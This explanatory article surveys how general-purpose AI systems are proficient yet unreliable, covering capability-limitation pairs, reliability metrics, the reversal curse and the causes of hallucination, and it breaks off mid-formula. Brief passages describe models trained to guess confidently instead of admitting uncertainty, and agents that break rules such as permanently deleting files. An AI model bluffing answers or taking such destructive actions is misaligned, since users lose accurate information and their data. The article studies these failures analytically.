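# Capability-limitation pairs: how general-purpose AI systems can be proficient yet unreliable

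## What are capability-limitation pairs, and where does the idea come from?

A capability-limitation pair describes an AI system by stating a skill it shows together with a characteristic way in which it falls short. For example, a system may have broad factual knowledge but give inconsistent answers. The idea comes from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of a survey that grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report's short section on skills uses six pairs to describe the best systems of spring 2024.

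### General-purpose AI

Those systems were all general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whereas narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones. Even a model that works only in structural biology counts as general-purpose if it can do many different things there. "General-purpose" is a much weaker term than "artificial general intelligence", which refers to a possible future system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Bengio and the writing group also distinguished models from systems. A system consists of a model, which is the mathematical engine, and the parts that make it useful to people, such as a chat window and content filters. For example, GPT-4 was a model, and the ChatGPT app that ran on it was a system.

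Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it enormous amounts of data, mostly from the internet, and have it predict missing pieces, such as the 501st word of a Wikipedia article from the first 500. Its guesses are random at first, but training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce its mistakes. After weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, the model has acquired broad background knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers adapt it to the tasks people want done, using examples of good answers, comparisons of good and bad ones, or rewards and penalties. In 2024 this took millions of pieces of human feedback, much of it from contract workers.

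Nobody writes the skills in by hand, so developers have to find out afterwards what a system can do. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known benchmark, MATH, consists of mathematical problems ranging from primary-school to international-competition level. When researchers released it in 2021, general-purpose systems scored around 5%. Three years later, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%, according to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

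Many newer tests are designed for agents. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, for example to browse websites, edit files and run code. Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with extra software called scaffolding.

### Why a capability is an inference

Researchers cannot observe a capability directly, so they form an impression of what a system can do by summarising its behaviour over many contexts. Behaviour here means the system's outputs and the circumstances in which it produces them. Bengio and the writing group noted in 2024 that the field had no widely accepted definition of "capability".

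People who test a model can underestimate or overestimate what it can do. After some models were already on the market, users discovered that the models solved harder problems when told to think step by step. Anyone who had tested them without that instruction had underestimated them. Testing a model without tools can also lead to an underestimate, since a model with a web browser can do things it cannot do alone. People overestimate a system when it performs well in the test but poorly in other settings. The choice of test items also affects the result. Bengio cited two studies in which language models failed more often at counting and arithmetic when the numbers were rare in their training data, so whether such a model "can count" depends partly on which numbers the examiner picks.

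Two experts can therefore look at the same mixed record of successes and failures and disagree about whether the system has the skill. The pairs were meant for this kind of disagreement.

### The six pairs of May 2024

Seen skill by skill, Bengio and the writing group wrote, the most capable systems "show partial proficiency but are not perfectly reliable". Experts often disagreed on whether a system could be said to have a given skill at all, and the group offered pairs as one way to look at the matter. A pair lets both camps put their evidence on record without settling the yes-or-no question. The six pairs made these claims about the systems of the time:

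- Knowledge and inconsistency. Models encoded an extensive range of facts from the public internet. They missed subtle factual differences and sometimes contradicted themselves, so a user could not count on getting the knowledge out.
- Creativity and hallucination. Models could generate new text and images. This could also lead them to fabricate content, and language models commonly produced citations, biographies and facts that did not exist, which researchers call hallucinations.
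- Common sense reasoning and causality. In some circumstances models showed broad everyday knowledge, worked through fairly complex problems step by step and picked up new patterns from the prompt. Even where they appeared to reason correctly, they might not have identified the underlying causes, and experts disputed how far the reasoning was genuine.
- Formal reasoning and compositionality. With tools and several attempts, language models could do some tasks in mathematics, programming and the natural sciences; Anthropic's Claude 3 came close to graduate-level experts on one science benchmark. But the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, has in principle fundamental limitations in compositional reasoning, which means solving a problem by combining the solutions of its parts.
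- Forecasting and novel concepts. Language models that could retrieve information matched the combined forecasts of experts on the probability of future events, within restricted domains. Their ability to synthesise entirely new concepts appeared limited.
- Simulation and embodiment. Models could simulate people in virtual environments, as when 25 agents running on ChatGPT populated a virtual town and behaved in some respects like its human inhabitants. They could not yet effectively control physical robots.

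The capability and the limitation are not related in the same way in every pair. Creativity and hallucination are close to being the same behaviour, because a model that can write an original sentence can also cite an article that doesn't exist. Forecasting and inventing concepts are not linked in this way, and neither are simulating a town and controlling a robot arm. In those pairs, the limitation is a neighbouring skill that the systems lacked.

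The support for the claims was uneven too. The group cited several studies on invented citations and biographies, but only one recent study for the forecasting claim. The limitation in compositional reasoning came from a theoretical result about the transformer, and the group said it was unclear how much this mattered in practice.

### What the later editions kept

Bengio also chaired the full report of January 2025, which involved 96 experts, and its February 2026 successor, which had guidance from more than 100 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Neither edition repeats the six pairs, but both keep a cruder format that appeared alongside them in 2024, separate lists of what most experts agreed AI could and could not do.

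| Edition | Most experts agreed that AI could | Most experts agreed that AI could not |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Assist programmers and write short programs; converse fluently over several turns; solve textbook mathematics and science problems | Do useful robotic tasks such as housework; reliably avoid false statements; develop entirely novel complex ideas |
| January 2025 | Do small to medium-sized software tasks; create images that are hard to tell from photographs; converse fluently in many languages; find and summarise information from many sources; work with text, video and speech together; solve textbook problems at up to graduate level | Do useful robotic tasks such as housework; consistently avoid false statements; carry out long projects independently, such as multi-day programming or research |
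| February 2026 | Converse fluently in many languages; write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks; create highly realistic images and short videos; solve exam-style mathematics and science problems at graduate level; contribute to research, for example through literature reviews and data analysis | Carry out multi-day projects independently; avoid false statements with very high reliability; do useful robotic tasks such as housework; solve problems that need novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning; perform as well in languages with much less digital presence than English |

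False statements and housework appear in the right-hand column every time. "Entirely novel complex ideas" dropped out in 2025 and returned a year later in a narrower form, as mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. Long independent projects first appeared in 2025, by which time companies had begun to invest heavily in agents.

In the January 2025 edition, Bengio and the writing group still paired capabilities with limitations in their prose. They set average scores above 92% on undergraduate-level knowledge tests beside invented citations, simple common-sense errors and a frequent failure to spot self-contradictory arguments. They paid more attention than in 2024 to mistakes that people would not make. A model trained on the statement that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany could not always correctly answer who the ninth Chancellor was. Adding obviously irrelevant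 sentences to a primary-school word problem greatly reduced accuracy, by 17.5% for a preview version of o1. As problems required more steps, errors accumulated faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. Similarly, agents succeeded at many tasks of low to medium complexity but failed when the work took many steps.

Such lists go out of date quickly. The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note saying that, on a test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. Later in 2025 the team began publishing updates between editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moved too fast for a single annual report.

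### Where the word "jagged" comes from

By 2026 the writers were using the word "jagged" for the mixture of strength and failure that the pairs described. The term is older than the pairs. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* to explain the results of an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom worked with GPT-4 and some without. On 18 realistic consulting tasks, those with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results of more than 40% higher quality. The researchers had also chosen one business problem that they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. On that problem, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those who worked without it. The researchers concluded that AI can succeed at one task and fail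 at another that looks about equally difficult to a person.

Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, illustrated the idea in *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked readers to imagine a fortress wall with some towers that jut out into the countryside and others that fold back towards the centre. Tasks get harder the further they lie from the centre. AI can do those inside the wall, but the wall is invisible. In Mollick's example, GPT-4 wrote good sonnets but kept missing the word count when asked for a poem of exactly 50 words. He attributed this to the model processing text in tokens, chunks that don't always match whole words.

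The phrase "jagged intelligence" came a little later. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a message that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote on 25 July 2024. Karpathy wanted a name for how the best models could solve complex mathematics problems yet answer incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. O'Toole thinks the paper probably inspired the phrase. Accounts of the origin differ mainly because they trace different phrases. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, credits Karpathy with "jagged intelligence", while the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces "jagged" to Mollick's study.

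The observation behind the word "jagged" is much older than the word. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, connect it with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 finding that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. Because people are uneven too, they define a model as jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from typical human ones. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

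Calling a model "jagged" is less specific than stating a pair. It means only that the model has unexpected strengths and weaknesses somewhere, while stating a pair requires naming one of each.

### The limitations listed in February 2026

Bengio and colleagues described AI systems' weaknesses under four headings, using evidence from before December 2025. The reliability heading includes much of what the knowledge and creativity pairs covered: invented facts and citations, and answers that change when they should not. It adds failures with images, such as miscounting the objects in a scene.

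A second heading covers long tasks, which none of the pairs had addressed. Agents often lost track of their progress, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a whole task. In software development, the most capable systems succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours. They reached 80% success only when the tasks were limited to about 25 minutes.

The 2026 edition reports more progress on physical tasks than its list of things AI could not do might suggest. Robots running on the newest models could follow a command such as "clean the kitchen" by carrying out a series of steps in an unfamiliar room, but only under controlled conditions. Unusually shaped objects and unexpected events still caused failures.

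The fourth heading, on languages and cultures, has no counterpart among the six pairs. Models performed best in English, and an evaluation across 83 languages found substantially lower performance in those with non-Latin scripts or few digital resources. In another study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia. This unevenness differs from that in the 2024 pairs because the skill stays the same and only the country in the question changes.

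## What does it mean to be proficient without being reliable?

Bengio and the writing group called the systems of 2024 partly proficient but not perfectly reliable, a phrase that fits two different situations. A system may always fail on some tasks, or it may sometimes fail on every task, and an average score doesn't show which is the case.

Two models can both score 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks but differ in how consistently they solve each task. Model A always solves the same 80 tasks and never solves the other 20. Model B has a probability of 0.8 of solving each task, so it fails different tasks on different runs. Real models vary from run to run partly because they draw each token at random from a probability distribution. Developers can remove most of this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and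 colleagues, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers.

Someone who runs the benchmark once sees about 80 successes from either model. It takes repeated runs to tell them apart.

### Running the same task again

Researchers measure repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Both are averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. For Model A, both scores stay the same however many attempts it makes. For Model B, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.2⁵, or about 99.97%.

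| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five) | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 (five successes in five) | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Programmers adopted pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the one program that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service. In the benchmark, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed. The agent has to follow the shop's written rules, and it succeeds only if the shop's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needs. The simulated customer words things a little differently each time, so pass^k here also reflects how consistently the agent handles small variations in the conversation.

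OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. That puts it between the two imaginary models. Its score would have stayed at 61% if it had always failed the same tasks, like Model A, and dropped to about 2% (0.61⁸) if it had had a 61% chance on every attempt at every task, like Model B.

Much newer agents show the same mixture. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require many steps and exact changes to the state of a software product. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 solved 59% of the tasks in all three attempts and 88% in at least one, so it had mixed results on 29% and never solved the other 12%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 25%.

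The average score alone doesn't determine pass^k, since 0.8⁵ is right for Model B but wrong for Model A. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate it task by task. They run each task n times, count the successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate is 22%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 33%. This shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the corresponding shortcut for pass@k consistently underestimates it.

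The choice of k also matters. On his blog, Brooker (2026) treats a twenty-sided die as a model that succeeds 5% of the time. Its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. He calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving", but says that someone who tries an agent ten times and succeeds once will conclude that the product is junk. He makes an exception for simple tasks with a dependable checker and no person involved.

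Outcome consistency, the last row of the table, comes from Rabanser and colleagues. For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)², which they average over all tasks. The value is 1 when a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Small samples inflate it. Running Model B only five times per task would give 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because five runs often come out more one-sided than the model's true success rate. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages, avoids rewarding consistent failure by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt score, which gives 1 for Model A and 0.64 for Model B.

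The distinction between proficiency and reliability could become irrelevant once models are good enough, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents are still far from that level on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent. The possible gap between average score and pass^5 also narrows before accuracy reaches 100%. With an average score of 80%, pass^5 can lie anywhere from 33% to 80%, but with an average of 99%, it must lie between 95% and 99%.

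### Choosing between Model A and Model B

Model B is the better choice for writing code that automatic tests can check. A program can rerun it until the tests pass, which takes 1.25 attempts on average and solves nearly every task. Retrying doesn't help with the 20 tasks Model A fails. Even without a checker, a user can run Model B five times and take the majority answer, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 94% on questions with two possible answers. Both methods depend on the attempts being independent and on failed attempts doing no damage.

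An agent that issues refunds doesn't meet the second condition. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two, which exposes the airline to complaints and possibly lawsuits. Model A is preferable here if the airline knows which requests the model gets wrong and can send those to its staff. Without that knowledge, customers face failures one time in five, as they would with Model B.

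A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful, so Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving consistency out of the assessment in such cases. They also expect less reliability from a system whose work a person reviews before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

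### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one part of reliability. As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out, τ-bench does not test what happens when somebody rewords the instructions or a tool breaks. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found four recurring concerns in how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing judge their systems: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and applied them to 15 models. Over 24 months of releases, the models' reliability had improved only slightly.

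**Consistency** means getting the same result when a task is repeated under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and tests it on one run, then reads, tests and edits on the next. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the agent scores 1 for mix. The order differs in two of three places, so it scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, for sequence. For resource use, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean for each resource, such as time or money, then average the results and raise e to the negative of that average. If the average is 0.5, the agent scores e^−0.5, or 0.61.

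**Robustness** means keeping up performance when conditions change in ways that should not matter. The measure is a ratio of accuracies, with a cap at 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing a model's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before the change. They calculate this ratio separately for paraphrased instructions, for faults such as a search service that stops responding, and for harmless changes in the environment, such as a database that returns its fields in a different order. A model that falls from 80% to 60% when testers paraphrase the instructions has a robustness of 0.75, while a weaker model that falls from 40% to 38% has 0.95. The ratio doesn't show whether a model still solves the same tasks. If a model solves tasks 1 to 80 with the original wording and tasks 21 to 100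 with the paraphrase, its robustness is a perfect 1, although the new wording changed the result on 40 tasks.

**Predictability** concerns whether users can tell from a system's stated confidence when to trust it. One of its two components is calibration, the match between confidence and success. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. To measure calibration, testers group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The result is the expected calibration error, which Rabanser and colleagues subtract from 1 to score calibration.

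Discrimination is a model's ability to give its successes higher confidence than its failures. Testers pair every success with every failure and measure the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. If a model gets four tasks right with confidences of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and a fifth wrong with 65%, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so its discrimination is 0.75.

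A model can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. The Brier score takes account of both. It uses the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, averaged over all tasks; again, Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1. Here are two ways in which a model that gets 80 of 100 tasks right could state its confidence:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
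|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on the 80 successes, 30% on the 20 failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Ties count as half in the discrimination column, as is usual. The model whose confidence is always 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The other model is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone for the predictability dimension.

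Model A could in principle reach 1 on all three measures by stating 100% confidence on the tasks it can do and 0% on the rest. Before Model B attempts a task, the best honest forecast of its success is 80%. After the attempt, it could improve on that forecast by checking its work, and Rabanser and colleagues ask agents for their confidence at that point.

**Safety** here means only how often an agent breaks rules it should respect while doing a legitimate task, and how much harm results. Two file-management agents may both be 80% accurate, even though one occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder and the other has twice permanently deleted documents. To account for such differences, Rabanser and colleagues weight each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. They then multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations and subtract the result from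 1 to get the safety score.

Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of the overall average, which covers the other three dimensions, because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that does something catastrophic on 1 task in 100 has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its overall reliability to 0.85. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4 tasks in 100 also has a safety score of 0.99, so even when safety is reported separately, readers need to check what the violations were. The researchers treat safety as a hard constraint, so no gain elsewhere can offset a decline in it.

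Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition cannot yet be applied to AI agents, which have no agreed definition of failure or fixed set of conditions, so they prefer to start measuring and formalise later. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. That evidence may expire whenever someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. The paper counts a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, but counts it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and hands the task to a person. By that standard,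 Model A could become highly reliable without solving any more tasks if it learned to recognise the 20 it cannot do and hand them to a person.

### When does a failure show that the ability is missing?

So far we have assumed that Model A "cannot" do those 20 tasks. Repeated failure is evidence for that, but something other than a lack of ability could be causing it.

Cognitive scientists separate competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb and has made a performance error, whereas an English speaker who fails to understand Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, and draws examples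 from studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air, which suggests that they expect things to fall and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

The danger is that every failure gets excused as a problem of "performance". Firestone's other case shows how to guard against this. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he still failed without the suspected obstacle, it became more likely that he lacked the ability. The format of a test can also be an obstacle for language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by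 Hu and Frank in which incidental demands of a task hid what models could do.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) turn the distinction into a definition. They begin with what they take to be the usual view among practitioners: a model has an ability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds. On this view, a model that does poorly with one prompt may still have the ability, because it may do well with another. But the view also counts accidental successes. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the correct sum without adding anything. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another largely by following shallow rules, such as answering yes when the statements shared enough words.

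Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. A model has an ability if, in some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to do a task when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, and they mean nothing mental by the word. They propose testing for this by checking that the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters, such as from 23 to 24, and stays the same when the change is irrelevant, such as from "23 + 34" to "the sum of 23 and 34". The model that obeyed the instruction to output 57 fails this test because it would still answer 57 after the switch to 24.

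On this account, a model that adds correctly only when the prompt tells it to work step by step can still add. The instruction raises the chance that an attempt will succeed without changing the aim of the output. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in the prompt may work differently, by getting the model to attempt the right task. But a model that gets "23 + 34" right and gives a different answer to "the sum of 23 and 34" fails the test for irrelevant changes, so its correct answer is poor evidence that it was adding at all. Sensitivity to wording can therefore count against the ability itself, as well as against reliability. Harding and Sharadin call their test coarse, and it needs some tolerance for a model like B, whose answer may change even when the prompt stays the same.

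A system can be proficient without being reliable. A model has an ability if it succeeds reliably in even one suitable set of conditions. To be reliable in use, it has to succeed in all the conditions its users are likely to create, including clumsy prompts.

On a task with many possible answers, a model that is right four times out of five is not guessing, and its occasional errors resemble the native speaker's slip. Whether 80% is enough for an ability depends on the threshold for reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by success probability into those that are practically impossible for a model, those it solves reliably, and those in between. Model A has 20 tasks in the impossible group and 80 in the reliable one. Model B's tasks are all in between if the threshold for "reliable" is 90%, but all reliable if it is 75%. Harding and Sharadin think the right threshold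 depends on the ability. A single success may be cause for concern if the ability is harmful, such as producing hate speech, because a malicious user can try 100 times, as with Brooker's die.

Model A's fixed failures look more like missing abilities, but the fault may lie in the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, such as wrong answer keys. Even a perfect agent would fail a task with a wrong answer key every time. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding task on which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse after an update, when it had only started formatting its code in a way the scoring did not accept. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and recommends looking for a stable pattern across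 groups of similar items.

A model may have an ability that a user can't access. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular deployment. Some customer-service systems let people choose only from a fixed menu of questions. If such a system runs on the model that has to work step by step, and its developer left the instruction to do so out of the prompt, the customer gets the wrong sum even though the model can add.

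## Why do models that know so much still contradict themselves and make things up?

Sometimes a model has learned a fact in training, but a particular question fails to bring it out. In other cases the model never learned the answer and makes one up. The user gets a fluent false sentence either way, but the causes and remedies differ.

A contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which of the two has happened. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The answers varied because the model was guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies, the latest from 2025, in which researchers detected made-up answers by asking related questions and comparing the replies. But models also contradict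 themselves about facts they have certainly learned.

### Facts that a model recalls in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up celebrities that no model could have read about, so that they could be sure of what a model had learned. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on facts about these celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts put the name first and 30 put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions, using questions that had not appeared in training.

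| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

GPT-3 learns to predict what comes next, so training on a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" makes the film title more probable after her name. Answering the reversed question depends on the probability of her name after the film title, which this training does not raise. A database user, by contrast, can look up the same entry by name or by film.

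GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Berglund and colleagues tried larger and smaller models, enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, and added other facts stated in both orders so that the model could pick up the pattern. None of this helped. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt, so it can do the logic but can't recall a fact from its training in the opposite order from the one it learned.

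The researchers found a similar effect with real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got a correct answer 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the famous child, GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though they counted a pair as a success if one of ten attempts was correct. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

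Later work traced the problem to the way developers train models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks in a text. In one test, GLM answered about 80% of reversed questions correctly and Llama answered none, but a different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and similar phrases intact. The sentence about Barrington would become something like "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same total amount of computing.

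Golovneva and colleagues argue that more data of the usual kind is not enough, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Einstein's birthday appears in many wordings, but an obscure person's birthday may appear in only one sentence, and the model then learns it only in the order that sentence uses. This sort of inconsistency is therefore most likely with obscure facts, which users are also least able to check from memory.

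### Why pre-training leads to invention

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace invented facts to pre-training. They show that a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used as a classifier, which accepts a statement if its probability is above some threshold and rejects it otherwise. They set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and imagine testing the classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half falsehoods picked at random.

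The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement too little probability, and most of what is missing has to go to falsehoods. Adding up both kinds gives a lower limit on how often the model writes falsehoods:

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

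Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Pre-training keeps δ small because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling those statements' probabilities.

A model that has no information about someone's birthday might give each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on the valid half of the mixture and has an error rate of 50%. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

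The model could avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know". But it would then be bad at predicting text, which is the only thing pre-training rewards.

How often will a model face a question like this? Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then roughly 20% of any further birthday statements will be about people whose birthday didn't appear at all. The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once. Their number matters because it indicates how many other facts the model has never seen. With at least 99% probability, Kalai and colleagues prove,

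error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements and the facts follow no pattern that would let anyone work them out. With a billion birthday statements, the two middle terms come to about one percentage point, so a share of 20% means an error rate of at least 19% for a perfectly calibrated model. With a million statements the limit falls below 8%, and with ten thousand it drops below zero and rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above the share of facts seen once, so for large N the limit is close to the best possible. The result extends Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, who had not allowed for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer.

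Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. Rarity probably also accounts for much of this gap, since the less people have written online about a country's daily life, the more of its facts a model will have seen once or never. The scores don't measure how often models made up answers, because a model that declined to answer 88% of the questions about Ethiopia would score the same as one that guessed wrong on that 88%.

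Some falsehoods have causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes the word in chunks such as "D" and "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Models also repeat errors from their training text, and they fail on problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message.

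### Why inventions survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does reduce falsehoods, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to how researchers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to produce models that always guess, much as students guess on exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

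Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer with invented details.

As a remedy, they want each question to state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

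p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

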